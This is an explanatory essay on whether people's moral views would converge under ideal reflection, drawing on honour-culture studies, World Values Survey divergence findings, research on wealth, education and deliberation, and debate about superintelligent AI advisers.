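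But most Southerners no longer keep herds, and they now have police. Those earlier circumstances may explain where the custom came from, but not why Southerners would still approve of it on reflection. Doris and Plakias also argue that the two groups don't disagree about the relevant facts. Both recognise the same remarks as insults, and there seems to be no relevant difference in their religious beliefs.

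This doesn't rule out every factual disagreement. A Southerner may think that a man who ignores one insult will face many more, and a Northerner may think the opposite. If so, better evidence about what happens to men who walk away might bring their views closer.

Fitzpatrick lists explanations of this kind, but his own reply to Doris and Plakias is that the people in these studies had probably never examined their views. He relies on a psychological theory in which children absorb the rules of their community without noticing, and those rules later produce quick, emotional judgements. People often can't say why they find something wrong, and seldom compare such judgements with the rest of what they believe. The Southern employers and the Chinese students were therefore probably giving the judgements with which reflective equilibrium begins, so their disagreement is weak evidence of where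 it would end.

The philosopher Stephen Stich, who helped develop that theory, draws the opposite conclusion from it. He argues that people who start with different judgements will mostly end up with different ones, because reflective equilibrium only makes their existing beliefs more consistent. Fitzpatrick answers that real coherence requires a person's moral views not only to be free of contradictions but also to support one another and fit with a growing body of science. Meeting these requirements might force major changes. He concludes that philosophers have not described reflective equilibrium precisely enough for anyone to say who is right.

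In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, agents that started with different rules rarely agreed, which gives Stich some support. But the simulations did not include scientific knowledge, which Fitzpatrick hopes would limit the choices of real people.

Some critics doubt that the studies found a moral disagreement. Southern employers might think the killing was wrong but be readier to forgive it. Fitzpatrick also notes that both groups of students seem to have cared about the innocent man and about peace in the town, but they differed in how they weighed the two. This supports the hope that human beings share basic values, but it gives less support to WAM-convergence, which also requires people to agree about the weights.

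Fitzpatrick's reply also weakens Smith's argument. People can agree, as well as disagree, just because of the rules they absorbed as children. So if unreflective disagreement isn't evidence against convergence under ideal reflection, unreflective agreement isn't evidence for it either.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The rival explanations of moral agreement lead us to expect different things in cases that historians could in principle look for.

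| Why people came to agree | Societies with no contact | People who lose by the change |
|---|---|---|
| They reasoned their way to a moral truth | Often reach the same view | Some accept it because of the arguments |
| One wave of influence spread | Have no particular reason to agree | Accept it where the influence is strong |
| Their economies favoured certain values | Agree if their economies are alike | Accept it when it begins to pay |
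| Most people wanted better treatment, and empathy grew | Agree once ordinary people gain power | Mostly resist, unless empathy moves them |
| They were under pressure to conform | Have no particular reason to agree | Obey first and believe later |

The best evidence for Smith's view would be several societies that reached the same moral view separately, after argument, at different stages of economic development, and against the interests of those who had to change. The evidence would be stronger if people kept the view after any pressure to hold it had gone. Such cases may be rare, because most of the changes Huemer describes sped up in the last two centuries, when societies traded with, conquered and imitated one another more than ever before.

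An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose you start out thinking that moral truth and outside influence are equally likely to explain two countries' moral views. If the countries have been in close contact, you might give them a 90% chance of agreeing under the first explanation and an 80% chance under the second. Learning that they agree should then raise your confidence in the first explanation only from 50% to about 53%. If they had no contact and the change required sacrifices, the chances might be 60% and 10%, and learning that they agree should raise your confidence to about 86%.

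The most useful evidence about disagreement would come from people who had already examined their views carefully. Brian Leiter, whom Fitzpatrick cites, thinks moral philosophers come closest to this. He considers their long history of disagreement a bigger problem for realists than the studies of Southerners. Fitzpatrick replies that philosophers may be nearly as biased as everyone else. Researchers could instead give Northerners and Southerners the same facts and plenty of time to examine their views on honour, then see whether those views converged.

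Even in the best historical case, we might not be able to tell whether moral agreement came from moral truth or from human nature. If two isolated peoples both gave up slavery even though their rulers lost a great deal by it, they might have discovered that it was wrong, or they might have acted on a sympathy that all human beings inherit.

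## Whether wealth brings values together

Liberal values may have spread because they suit rich economies. Historians can test this idea only against laws, wars and written records. But since 1970 researchers have also surveyed large numbers of people about their values, and repeated the surveys as countries grew richer. If wealth makes moral views converge, these surveys should show it.

### Growing up secure

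The political scientist Ronald Inglehart developed the best-known theory of how prosperity changes values, partly with Christian Welzel. *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (Inglehart 2007) bases the theory on two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to whatever they need most urgently. Nearly everyone wants freedom, but people who fear hunger or invasion put food and safety first, and will often obey a strong leader who promises both. People who can take survival for granted care more about expressing themselves and having a say. The socialization hypothesis is that people form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. A country's values therefore change mainly as younger people who grew up secure replace older people who didn't.

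In 1970 Inglehart asked people in six Western European countries which goals their country should pursue first. He called those who chose goals such as fighting rising prices and maintaining order materialists, and those who chose goals such as free speech and more say in government decisions postmaterialists. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than twelve to one among people aged 65 and over, but postmaterialists were the larger group among those aged 18 to 25.

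Inglehart and Welzel tested whether people become more materialist as they age by following each generation through surveys repeated almost every year until 2000. No generation was more materialist at the end than at the start. All of them became more materialist when inflation was high and moved back when it fell, which is unsurprising because one of the survey answers was about rising prices. In the United States, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about three to one in the early 1970s, but by about 2000 postmaterialists outnumbered materialists by 2.5 to one. In poor countries without much economic growth in the previous fifty years, young and old had similar values. This suggests that people become postmaterialist because they grew up secure, rather than because they are young.

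Postmaterialists are also more likely to accept divorce, homosexuality, abortion and euthanasia. If Owen grew up in comfort and Marta's family often lacked necessities, Inglehart's theory might explain part of their disagreement. But we still wouldn't know which of them was right. Security might have freed Owen from a fear that distorts people's judgement, or it might have made him slow to notice how vulnerable some patients are.

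Inglehart's surveys made people rank goals, because almost everyone approves of all of them when they don't have to choose. So a woman who ranks order first in one decade and free speech first in the next may not have changed her mind about the value of either, and may just feel that she now has enough order.

The theory is also hard to test on countries that became rich without their values changing much. Inglehart didn't expect Kuwait to be especially postmaterialist, because many people there didn't grow up taking survival for granted. This is reasonable, but a defender could say the same about any rich country with traditional values. To rule that explanation out, researchers would need to measure how secure people felt as children.

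If every country became secure, and security had the same effect everywhere, values would eventually converge on self-expression. Inglehart did not predict this for the foreseeable future. He expected countries to follow "parallel trajectories", changing in the same direction without getting any closer (Talhelm 2026, *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*).

### Forty years of the World Values Survey

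In 2024 Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether values had converged, using the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples of adults since 1981. They analyzed the answers of 406,185 people, in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice, to 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves, the last of which ended in 2022.

They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the answers for each country. Then, for each question in each wave, they calculated the standard deviation of the country averages, which measures how far apart the countries are. For example, if three countries score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on a question and later score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the standard deviation doubles, although the overall average stays the same.

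The countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. According to Talhelm, the spread across all 40 grew by 28%. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Divergence tended to be greatest on the questions most closely tied to the values that wealth is supposed to spread. Welzel calls these emancipative values, and they favour individual freedom over obedience to the group.

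Average scores on the most divergent questions became more liberal in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. The table compares some pairs of places. The figures for Australia and Pakistan come from the first and last surveys in each country, and those for Canada and Hong Kong run from 2000 to about 2020. Over that period, income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000.

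| View | Western country | Asian country or city | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in a child | Australia: 39%, then 18% | Pakistan: 32%, then 49% | 7 points, then 31 |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia: 0.45, then 0.74 | Pakistan: 0.10, then 0.15 | 0.35, then 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada: 0.49, then 0.74 | Hong Kong: 0.29, then 0.44 | 0.20, then 0.30 |
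| Responsibility is an important quality in a child | Canada: 53%, then 47% | Hong Kong: 19%, then 52% | 34 points, then 5 |

Talhelm uses the last pair to illustrate divergence, because the share rose in Hong Kong and fell in Canada. But Hong Kong started far below Canada, so these opposite changes brought the two almost level.

The survey has added countries over the years, which could by itself have made the sample more varied. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with only the countries that took part in at least three, four or five waves. Values had diverged even among the 18 countries with at least five waves, but the average change was small. A typical country moved away from the global median by about 0.003 per wave on the scale from 0 to 1.

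Other results give more support to the idea that wealth brings values together. Countries with similar incomes tended to hold similar values throughout the forty years, and income predicted similarity better than anything else Jackson and Medvedev tested. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike. On a scale that made the effects comparable, the link between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. Values seem to have converged within regions while the regions moved apart.

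Jackson and Medvedev found that the more a country's citizens agree with one another, the further their values tend to be from the rest of the world's. Norwegians, for example, largely accept divorce and abortion, while Ghanaians largely agree on different values.

The divergence also slowed. Among 33 countries with data for three decades, values were more spread out in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but the spread did not differ significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

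### Is the divergence temporary?

If ten countries all score 0.2 on accepting homosexuality and then move to 0.8 one after another, the standard deviation of their scores rises from zero to 0.3 when five have moved, then returns to zero when the last one has. A researcher who stopped halfway would report sharp divergence, even though the countries would later agree completely.

The slowdown fits this story, but it would also occur if Western countries had finished changing and other countries were never going to follow. *World Value Drift*, another post on Overcoming Bias, suggests that elites around the world are probably much closer to the Western trend than their fellow citizens, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. The post gives no data for this. It calls the divergence mildly good news, on the grounds that a diversity of values is good.

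Inglehart's theory gives another reason to wait. Many of those who answered the 2020 survey in Hong Kong grew up when the city was much poorer. If people form their values in childhood, as Inglehart argues, the effect of Hong Kong's present wealth will show only when today's children are old enough to be surveyed. Jackson and Medvedev accept that this could be true of the Gulf states, but think people there may instead have embraced Islam more firmly to distinguish themselves from the West.

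Their method also counts every country equally, so Norway affects the result as much as India, which has more than two hundred times as many people. If a few small countries moved away from the rest while the largest ones moved closer together, the result could show divergence even though most of the world's people had converged.

Talhelm thinks that wealth may push some groups apart. He compares wealth to water on a seed. As people get richer, they can do more of what they already wanted to do, so groups that started with slightly different values become more different. He credits a similar idea to the historian Fernand Braudel, who thought that medieval civilisations resembled one another because poverty left them few possibilities.

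Talhelm tests this in China, where rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour and wheat farmers mostly didn't. He compared how much of each province's farmland grew rice with how collectivist its people were, judging by divorce rates, how many people lived alone and how many households contained three generations. The correlation rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, while income per person rose from roughly $100 to $10,000. Incomes grew slightly faster in the rice provinces, so if wealth simply made people individualistic, the difference between rice and wheat provinces should have shrunk.

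This is suggestive, but China has only about thirty provinces, so a change of that size could be chance. Talhelm also expects his model to work better for attitudes than for behaviour that depends directly on money, such as living alone, and his Chinese evidence is about that kind of behaviour.

He has better support from a study in which economists measured preferences such as patience, altruism and willingness to take risks in about 80,000 people across 76 countries. Men and women differed more in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.67 between income per person and the size of the difference. Men and women in the same country live under the same economy, so it is hard to explain the difference by saying that one group has yet to become modern.

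Nobody has separated the effect of wealth from the effects of the trade, bigger cities and schooling that come with it. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports that people with more education tend to hold values closer to Western ones. Membership of a bloc may matter too. Talhelm cites research in which the values of European Union countries converged between 1992 and 2011, while the Union and its neighbours grew further apart in their values.

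### Would people give more if they were richer?

The surveys cover people who are at most a few times richer than their parents. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what would happen if technology made the people who run society millions of times richer than we are. A second house usually adds less to someone's life than the first did, but helping the thousandth stranger does about as much good as helping the first. So people who care even slightly about others should eventually prefer giving their money away to spending it on themselves.

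A formula with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is ln(*c*) + *ad*, where ln is the natural logarithm, *c* is what she spends on herself, *d* is what she gives away, and *a* is one per million dollars. An extra dollar spent on herself adds about 1/*c*, which shrinks as *c* grows, while an extra dollar given away always adds a millionth. The two are equal when *c* is $1 million, so she does best to spend up to $1 million on herself and give away the rest. She gives nothing if she has $500,000, half if she has $2 million, and 99% if she has $100 million.

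A person with $100 million doesn't need to be especially generous to give most of it away. Even if she cared only a tenth as much about other people as about herself, she would spend $10 million on herself and give away the other $90 million.

The result changes if she also wants something for herself that she never tires of. Suppose she likes monuments to herself, and every dollar she spends on them adds two millionths, however many monuments she already has. A dollar spent on monuments is always worth twice as much to her as a dollar given away. She therefore spends $500,000 on ordinary comforts, $99.5 million on monuments and nothing on anyone else. If she had $100 billion, she would still give nothing away.

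MacAskill and Moorhouse give other examples of wants that might never diminish. Someone might want two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand, or want to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. Two rivals might each want more monuments than the other, so neither could ever have enough. These wants are all coherent, so a person could keep them after ideal reflection if such reflection required only full information and consistency.

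Even if people did give away nearly everything, they might support different causes. Ines could spend 99% of her fortune on filling galaxies with calm minds, and Tomas could spend the same share of his on wild joy. The formula also fits a zealot who never tires of a cause and has never asked whether it is a good one. Vast wealth would make his cause much more powerful without giving him the *de dicto* motive to examine it.

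MacAskill and Moorhouse check the argument against what very rich people do now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. If they earn 5% a year on it, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital. They give about $50 billion a year to charity, or around 6% of that income, which is far less than the woman in the formula would have given.

This is weak evidence, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say. The 5% return is an assumption, and if the true figure were 10%, billionaires would be giving only about 3% of their income. Some may be investing now to give more later or in their wills. They may make some gifts for prestige rather than out of concern for anyone. People who become billionaires may also have been unusually attached to money or to their companies from the start, so we might learn little from their behaviour about what an ordinary person would do with a billion dollars.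 Following the same people before and after they came into money would provide better evidence.

The figures at least count against the idea that great wealth reliably makes people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that in rich countries, richer people may give away a smaller share of their money than poorer people. They still expect the share of resources spent altruistically to grow, though not necessarily to a majority, and they see no reason to think that the altruists would agree with one another.

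Altruists might also come to own more of the world's wealth without persuading anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who care about future generations have a reason to save rather than spend. Suppose altruists start with 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest everything at 5% a year, while everyone else spends enough that their wealth grows at only 2%. The altruists would own about 15% after one century and 77% after two. But patient saving works for any goal, and a zealot or a miser who wants to live forever would save just as patiently. And if people make the most important decisions in the next few decades, savers won't have had time to gain a much larger share of wealth.

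### When the shared list runs out

People who agree about health and income because both are useful may stop agreeing once they have plenty of them, as the book collector and the reader did. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two groups with different moral views, each listing improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing easily cured diseases and then ending extreme poverty. The groups could work through the lists together for a long time before finding that the later items differed. Eventually they would reach a point where one group's best future ruled out the other's.

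Suppose Ines and Tomas agree about how to spend the first $1 billion, and about nothing after that. They would appear to share all their values if they had $1 billion to spend, but would disagree about 99% of the spending if they had $100 billion. The diminishing returns that were supposed to make people generous once they had enough for themselves also apply to the goals Ines and Tomas share, so additional money would go to things they disagree about.

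The shared items may last longer than this suggests. Doctors keep inventing expensive treatments, so a society can become much richer and still have many useful ways to spend more on health. Many people also value health or knowledge for its own sake, and they could still agree that it was valuable after it stopped being useful for anything else. But they would still have to decide how much of it to give up for other things.

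There is some evidence that people disagree about different things as they become richer. Inglehart found that in rich countries, social class had come to matter less to how people voted, while questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage had come to matter more. Rigoli (2025), in *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale*, used the World Values Survey to measure how much people disagree with others in their own country. People in poorer countries were more divided about economic questions, such as how far the state should reduce inequality, while those in richer countries were more divided about a group of questions that included abortion and divorce.

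This only partly fits the idea that abundance ends agreement. Citizens of poorer countries were already divided over how to share out money, and they were more divided than citizens of richer countries about immigration and women's right to work. They agreed more about abortion and divorce because most of them held conservative views, which has little to do with whether health and income are useful. Rigoli compared countries at different levels of wealth, so his results don't show that any one country will change in the same way as it grows richer.

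Wealth lets people pursue more of what they already care about, without helping them work out what is worth caring about. It could settle part of the dispute over euthanasia. Some patients ask to die because nobody treats their pain properly or because they fear bankrupting their families. A rich enough country could pay for excellent care for all of them, and Marta and Owen would both vote for it. Their remaining disagreement would be about patients who have excellent care and no money worries but still ask to die.

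## Whether education and better advice bring values together

A good education might show Marta and Owen what is worth caring about, though money wouldn't. Suppose they take a year-long course in medical ethics. Lecturers correct their mistakes about places where euthanasia is legal. In seminars they practise spotting bad arguments and comparing their judgements about different cases. Meanwhile, nearly everyone they meet thinks patients should make their own decisions, and anyone who says otherwise gets odd looks.

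If Marta supports euthanasia by the end of the year, she may have learned new facts, started to reason better or picked up the values of the people around her. Ideal reflection includes better information and better reasoning, so a change they produced would be some evidence of what she would think under ideal conditions. A change that came from picking up other people's values would not be such evidence, because a course where everyone opposed euthanasia could just as easily have changed Owen's mind.

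### Schooling and Western values

Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values had moved apart, but they also cite research by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna in which educated people around the world had more in common with Americans. York University's *Globally, higher education linked to ‘WEIRD’ cultural values, York-led study finds* (2026) describes the published version, which covers nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70% of the countries, highly educated people were significantly more like Americans than people with little education were. For example, Russians with degrees were much more like Americans than other Russians were. White and Muthukrishna found no such pattern for income or social status, so educated people probably don't resemble Americans just because they are richer.

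The resemblance covers traits including individualism, trust in strangers, willingness to break with convention and analytical thinking. Someone who agrees with Huemer could say that schools teach people to think, and that clear thinking leads to liberal values wherever it happens. Muthukrishna prefers a cultural explanation. He calls schooling one of the most powerful systems of cultural transmission ever invented, and thinks school systems everywhere still show their Western origins.

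To separate these explanations, researchers need students who spend the same time in school but learn different things. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) compares such students in China, where provinces introduced new high-school textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. In a survey, university students who had used the new books thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets than those who had used the old ones, as the government had intended.

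The new books are unlikely to have made students better at reasoning in general, so the schools seem to have passed on values. White and Muthukrishna's pattern may have a different cause. But if the content of lessons can move students towards a government's views, agreement among people who had similar lessons is weak evidence that they reasoned their way to it.

### Does education change people's values at all?

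Educated people might also have had different values before they enrolled. According to MIDEM's *More educated, more pro-immigration* (2025), some scholars and policymakers want to expand education partly to reduce hostility to immigrants, because educated people tend to be less hostile. Expanding education would reduce hostility only if education itself makes people less hostile.

Changes to the school-leaving age provide a good test. When a government raises it, some teenagers have to stay in school for another year, while slightly older ones from similar families were allowed to leave. In *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, Cavaille and Marshall (2019) studied six such reforms in Denmark, France, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden. Later in life, people who had to stay in school longer were less likely to oppose immigration, to think it lowered their country's quality of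 life, or to feel close to far-right parties.

This is good evidence that schooling can change attitudes, but it doesn't show how. The extra year might have taught pupils facts about other countries or exposed them to tolerant teachers. It might also have helped them get jobs where they didn't compete with low-paid migrants, in which case their views would have changed because their interests did.

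University seems to change people's values less than the gap between graduates and non-graduates suggests. *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* (Simon, 2022) compared British graduates with their siblings who hadn't graduated. Siblings who grow up together share parents, a home and usually a neighbourhood, so the comparison removes many differences that surveys measure badly or miss. The table gives the gap between graduates and non-graduates on scales from 1 to 5, where a positive number means graduates are more liberal or left-wing.

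| Attitudes towards | No adjustments | Adjusted for measured background and earlier attitudes | Between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal roles for men and women | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Protecting the environment | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Inequality and regulation | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Simon concludes that graduates differ from other people mainly because of their backgrounds and the positions they reached after graduating. But the sibling samples were small. For gender roles, the margin of error runs from about −0.08 to 0.18, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the estimate made without comparing siblings. Simon argues that the small effects on gender roles and the environment would have been statistically significant in a larger sample, but this assumes the estimates would have stayed the same.

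Scott (2022) followed Britons born in 1970 and measured how each person's values changed when they graduated. According to PsyPost's *Getting a university degree might make people more socially liberal* (2022), graduates became less authoritarian and moved to the right on economic questions. Simon points out that Scott's estimates include later effects of having a degree, such as a better job. These effects might explain the move to the right, since people who expect to earn more have more to lose from high taxes.

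### What students learn to be sure of

In *College and the “Culture War”*, Broćić and Miles (2021) used a survey that followed 3,370 American teenagers from 2002 until their twenties. They found that graduates in almost every field were less likely than people who never went to college to say that there are no definite rights and wrongs for everybody. This contradicts critics of American universities, who have often accused them of teaching students that morality is relative.

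Graduates in the humanities, arts and social sciences also cared less about social order, by about a third of a standard deviation. People who had been actively religious as teenagers cared more about it, by about half that amount. Business graduates cared about order as much as people who hadn't been to college. Education made no detectable difference to how much people cared about others.

If college changed values mainly by improving students' reasoning, we might expect similar changes in every demanding subject. The difference between business and the humanities suggests that students also learn values from their particular courses. But students choose their subjects, and the survey asked about social order only in its last round, so Broćić and Miles couldn't check whether future humanities students already cared less about it.

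People can become more certain of their moral views without coming to agree. A student who leaves college convinced that there is one right answer about euthanasia may be harder to persuade than she was at eighteen. If graduates in many countries come to share values that their less educated neighbours reject, education can bring the views of graduates in different countries closer together while dividing them from their neighbours.

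### Kahan on skill and bias

Perhaps ordinary schooling teaches too little reasoning to make people agree. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether people who reason better about numbers are less divided over a political question. They asked about 1,100 American adults to interpret the results of an imaginary experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Among patients who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse.

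Only 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Many people wrongly conclude that the cream works because 223 is the biggest number. People who had scored well on a numeracy test were more likely to get the answer right.

Other participants saw the same numbers as results for cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Now liberals and conservatives tended to read the data in the way that suited their politics, and the most numerate were more divided than the rest. Kahan thinks people use their skill selectively, accepting an easy answer when they like it and looking harder at the numbers when they don't.

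This last result has not held up well. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* reports that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but numerate people did so no more than others. In a study of 746 Western Europeans working on a similar problem about immigration, numeracy again helped less when the right answer was politically unwelcome, but there was no evidence that the most numerate were more divided. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose researchers fixed their plan before collecting data, did not find the effect either.

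Kahan objected that some of these tests were too different from his to count as replications. *Dan Kahan tells this story* (Gelman 2018) reproduces an email in which he complained that one team's sample differed from his in size and in its spread of numeracy and political views. This is a fair complaint about a small sample, which could easily miss a real effect. But *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* mentions a 2023 experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues that took such concerns into account and still found no effect.

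It is therefore doubtful that skill with numbers makes people more divided. There is better evidence that it doesn't reliably remove political bias, though what looks like bias is sometimes reasonable. Someone who has good reason to think that gun bans reduce crime should double-check a table that seems to show the opposite, just as you would double-check a thermometer that showed frost in July.

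Ideal reflection is free from bias by definition, so Kahan's results can't show that it would fail to produce agreement. But they do give us reason to be wary of treating clever people as examples of ideal reflection. The handgun dispute was also about a fact, and the table contained the answer, whereas Marta and Owen have no such table for the question that still divides them.

### Professional philosophers

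Moral philosophers spend their careers on moral questions and know most of the arguments. If careful thought led everyone to the same view, we might expect to see signs of agreement among them.

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020 for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. On what makes acts right, 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. Deontology, which includes Kant's view, had 32% support, and consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, had 31%. Some philosophers chose more than one of these views.

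Most of these philosophers think there are moral truths, but they are split almost evenly among three theories of what those truths are. If exactly one of the theories is right, at least 63% of respondents don't lean towards it. Parfit would reply that the best versions of the theories agree, but few philosophers have accepted his argument.

The philosophers agreed more about some practical questions. About 82% thought abortion was permissible in an ordinary first-trimester case, and 75% thought capital punishment was impermissible. They were divided on eating meat, with 48% saying it was permissible in ordinary circumstances and 45% favouring a vegetarian or vegan diet. The agreement about abortion might come from good arguments, but it might also reflect where these philosophers work. Most are at universities in rich, English-speaking countries, where academics in other fields, such as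 chemistry, would probably give similar answers.

Philosophers' judgements also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers, other academics and members of the public pairs of moral problems in different orders. In one problem, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person, and in another, only by pushing someone in front of it. People judge the diversion more harshly if they have just read about the pushing. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else.

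After the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked the philosophers whether they accepted the general principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Their answers also depended substantially on the order in which they had just read the cases. So the path dependence that could change Marta's mind about euthanasia also seems to affect people with doctorates in philosophy.

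In a second experiment, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some participants to take their time and consider different ways of describing each case, but neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. These participants had only a few extra minutes, far less than the thousand years an ideal reasoner might have. An ideal reasoner could consider the cases in every order and notice when her answer changed, but she would still have to decide which answer to keep.

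Philosophers are an imperfect substitute for ideal reasoners for other reasons too, and these don't all bias the evidence in the same direction. They have similar training, and people who find moral argument pointless rarely join the profession, so they may agree more than equally careful people from elsewhere would. But philosophers build their reputations by objecting to other people's theories, and they don't publish papers to say things everyone accepts, such as that murder is wrong. This could make the profession look more divided than its members are. Philosophers also have only one lifetime in which to think about moral questions.

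### An ethics class and the campus restaurants

Philosophers may be too committed to their views to change them. Students have had less time to become attached to theirs. An experiment at the University of California, Riverside, tested how one class could affect students' views.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

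The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 included meat in both groups. The share fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and didn't change among the others. In a later experiment with new students, it fell from 51% to 42%. So moral argument, or something that came with it, can change what people do as well as what they say.

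Education doesn't always bring values together. When Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors, 60% of ethicists said it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But they found no clear difference between the two groups in how many had eaten meat at their last evening meal.

The class also made the students more divided. If we count everyone who didn't agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical as disagreeing, two randomly chosen students would differ about 41% of the time in the charity group and 49% of the time in the meat group. Disagreement rises like this when a good argument for a minority view persuades some people and not others. If the argument kept persuading more students, disagreement would peak when half of them accepted it and then decline.

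The students who studied meat mainly encountered the case for giving it up. Nobody knows whether that case would go on persuading them, and a skilful defence of eating meat might have moved them the other way. A better test of convergence would be to give one group the case against meat and another the case for it, then swap the readings. If the two groups ended up closer together than they started, and didn't simply believe whatever they had read last, the quality of the arguments would be a plausible explanation.

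### A weekend of discussion

Deliberative polls come closer to that test. Organisers invite a representative sample of citizens, give them briefing papers that cover several sides, and let them question experts and talk in small groups with a moderator. Participants answer the same questions before and after.

In September 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the proposals that had divided them most. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%. Voters in a comparison group who stayed home didn't change in this way.

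But these were mainly questions about policy. A Republican who changed his mind may have learned how long an application takes and kept all his values. Or he may have met immigrants in his group and come to care more about them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask separately about participants' factual beliefs, how much they cared about each group of people, and which policy they supported.

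Two parties' average views can also move closer while individuals disagree as much as ever. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin and colleagues studied individual discussion groups from 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. Opinions within a group became only slightly less spread out during discussion.

Discussion may do more to help people agree on what they are arguing about. Christian List and colleagues (2013) found that after deliberative polls, participants were more likely to order the options along the same scale, such as from least to most public spending, even if they preferred different points on it. The effect was larger for issues people hadn't thought much about before. Similarly, Marta and Owen could learn from a weekend of discussion that they disagree only about whether a patient can authorise a doctor to kill, and still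 disagree about it afterwards.

### Asking a superintelligence

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how much further people might get with advice from superintelligent AI (systems that think far better than any human) than with a weekend with some experts. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that philosophy may have made slow progress because human brains are unsuited to it. He compares great philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, which can only just manage it.

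The argument for expecting agreement is that good advisers could correct the factual mistakes and bad reasoning behind many moral disputes. Other disputes may persist because the questions are too hard for us. Advisers that were smarter, more open-minded and less biased than the wisest human might answer them, and people could accept the answers.

If philosophers are like dogs on their hind legs, as Bostrom suggests, their failure to agree is weak evidence of what better thinkers would do. But the comparison doesn't give us a reason to expect better thinkers to agree, since they might find more good arguments on every side.

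MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably become better at ethical reasoning than any human and come up with considerations nobody has thought of. But they doubt people would converge, because people would start with different moral views and want to reflect in different ways. If Marta's adviser held her firmest judgements fixed and Owen's looked for the simplest theory, both advisers could do their jobs perfectly and still recommend opposite laws.

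Marta could ask her adviser which way of reflecting is correct. If realism is true, the adviser might know, but a subjectivist has less reason to expect an answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people become subjectivists largely because they distrust the idea of objective correctness, so it would be odd for them to believe in one objectively correct way to reflect. They also ask why someone who didn't endorse that way of reflecting should follow it.

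Advisers could at least show people how much depends on such choices. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, from different starting points and with different methods. If nearly all of Marta's simulations ended with the same view of euthanasia, she would have excellent evidence that her starting point and method hardly mattered. An even split would suggest that they did matter. Running these simulations would be the closest anyone could come to observing ideal reflection, although somebody would have to decide which starting points and methods to include.

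It would also matter whether everyone used the same adviser. If a single AI system advised the whole world and everybody came to agree, its training might be the only reason. An early experiment with much weaker AI shows how this could happen. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had an AI mediator write statements for small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The researchers had trained the mediator to write statements that group members would endorse, so it is useful for finding a compromise, but the agreement is little evidence that the groups had found the right answer. Agreement among advisers that different people had built and trained separately would be stronger evidence.

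People might choose advisers who already agree with them, as politicians often do. If nine out of ten good advisers thought Marta was wrong about euthanasia, she could keep interviewing until she found the tenth. She could do this honestly, because an adviser who shared her view of killing might seem to her the only one who took the question seriously.

Many people wouldn't ask for moral advice at all. Most of us already refuse to do what a wiser version of ourselves would advise when we dislike the conclusion, and a superintelligent adviser has no obvious way to change that without manipulating us. Two selfish people could own advisers that agreed completely about what would make the world better, yet ask them only how to live longer and get richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to think that better advice alone would make people more interested in finding out what is good.

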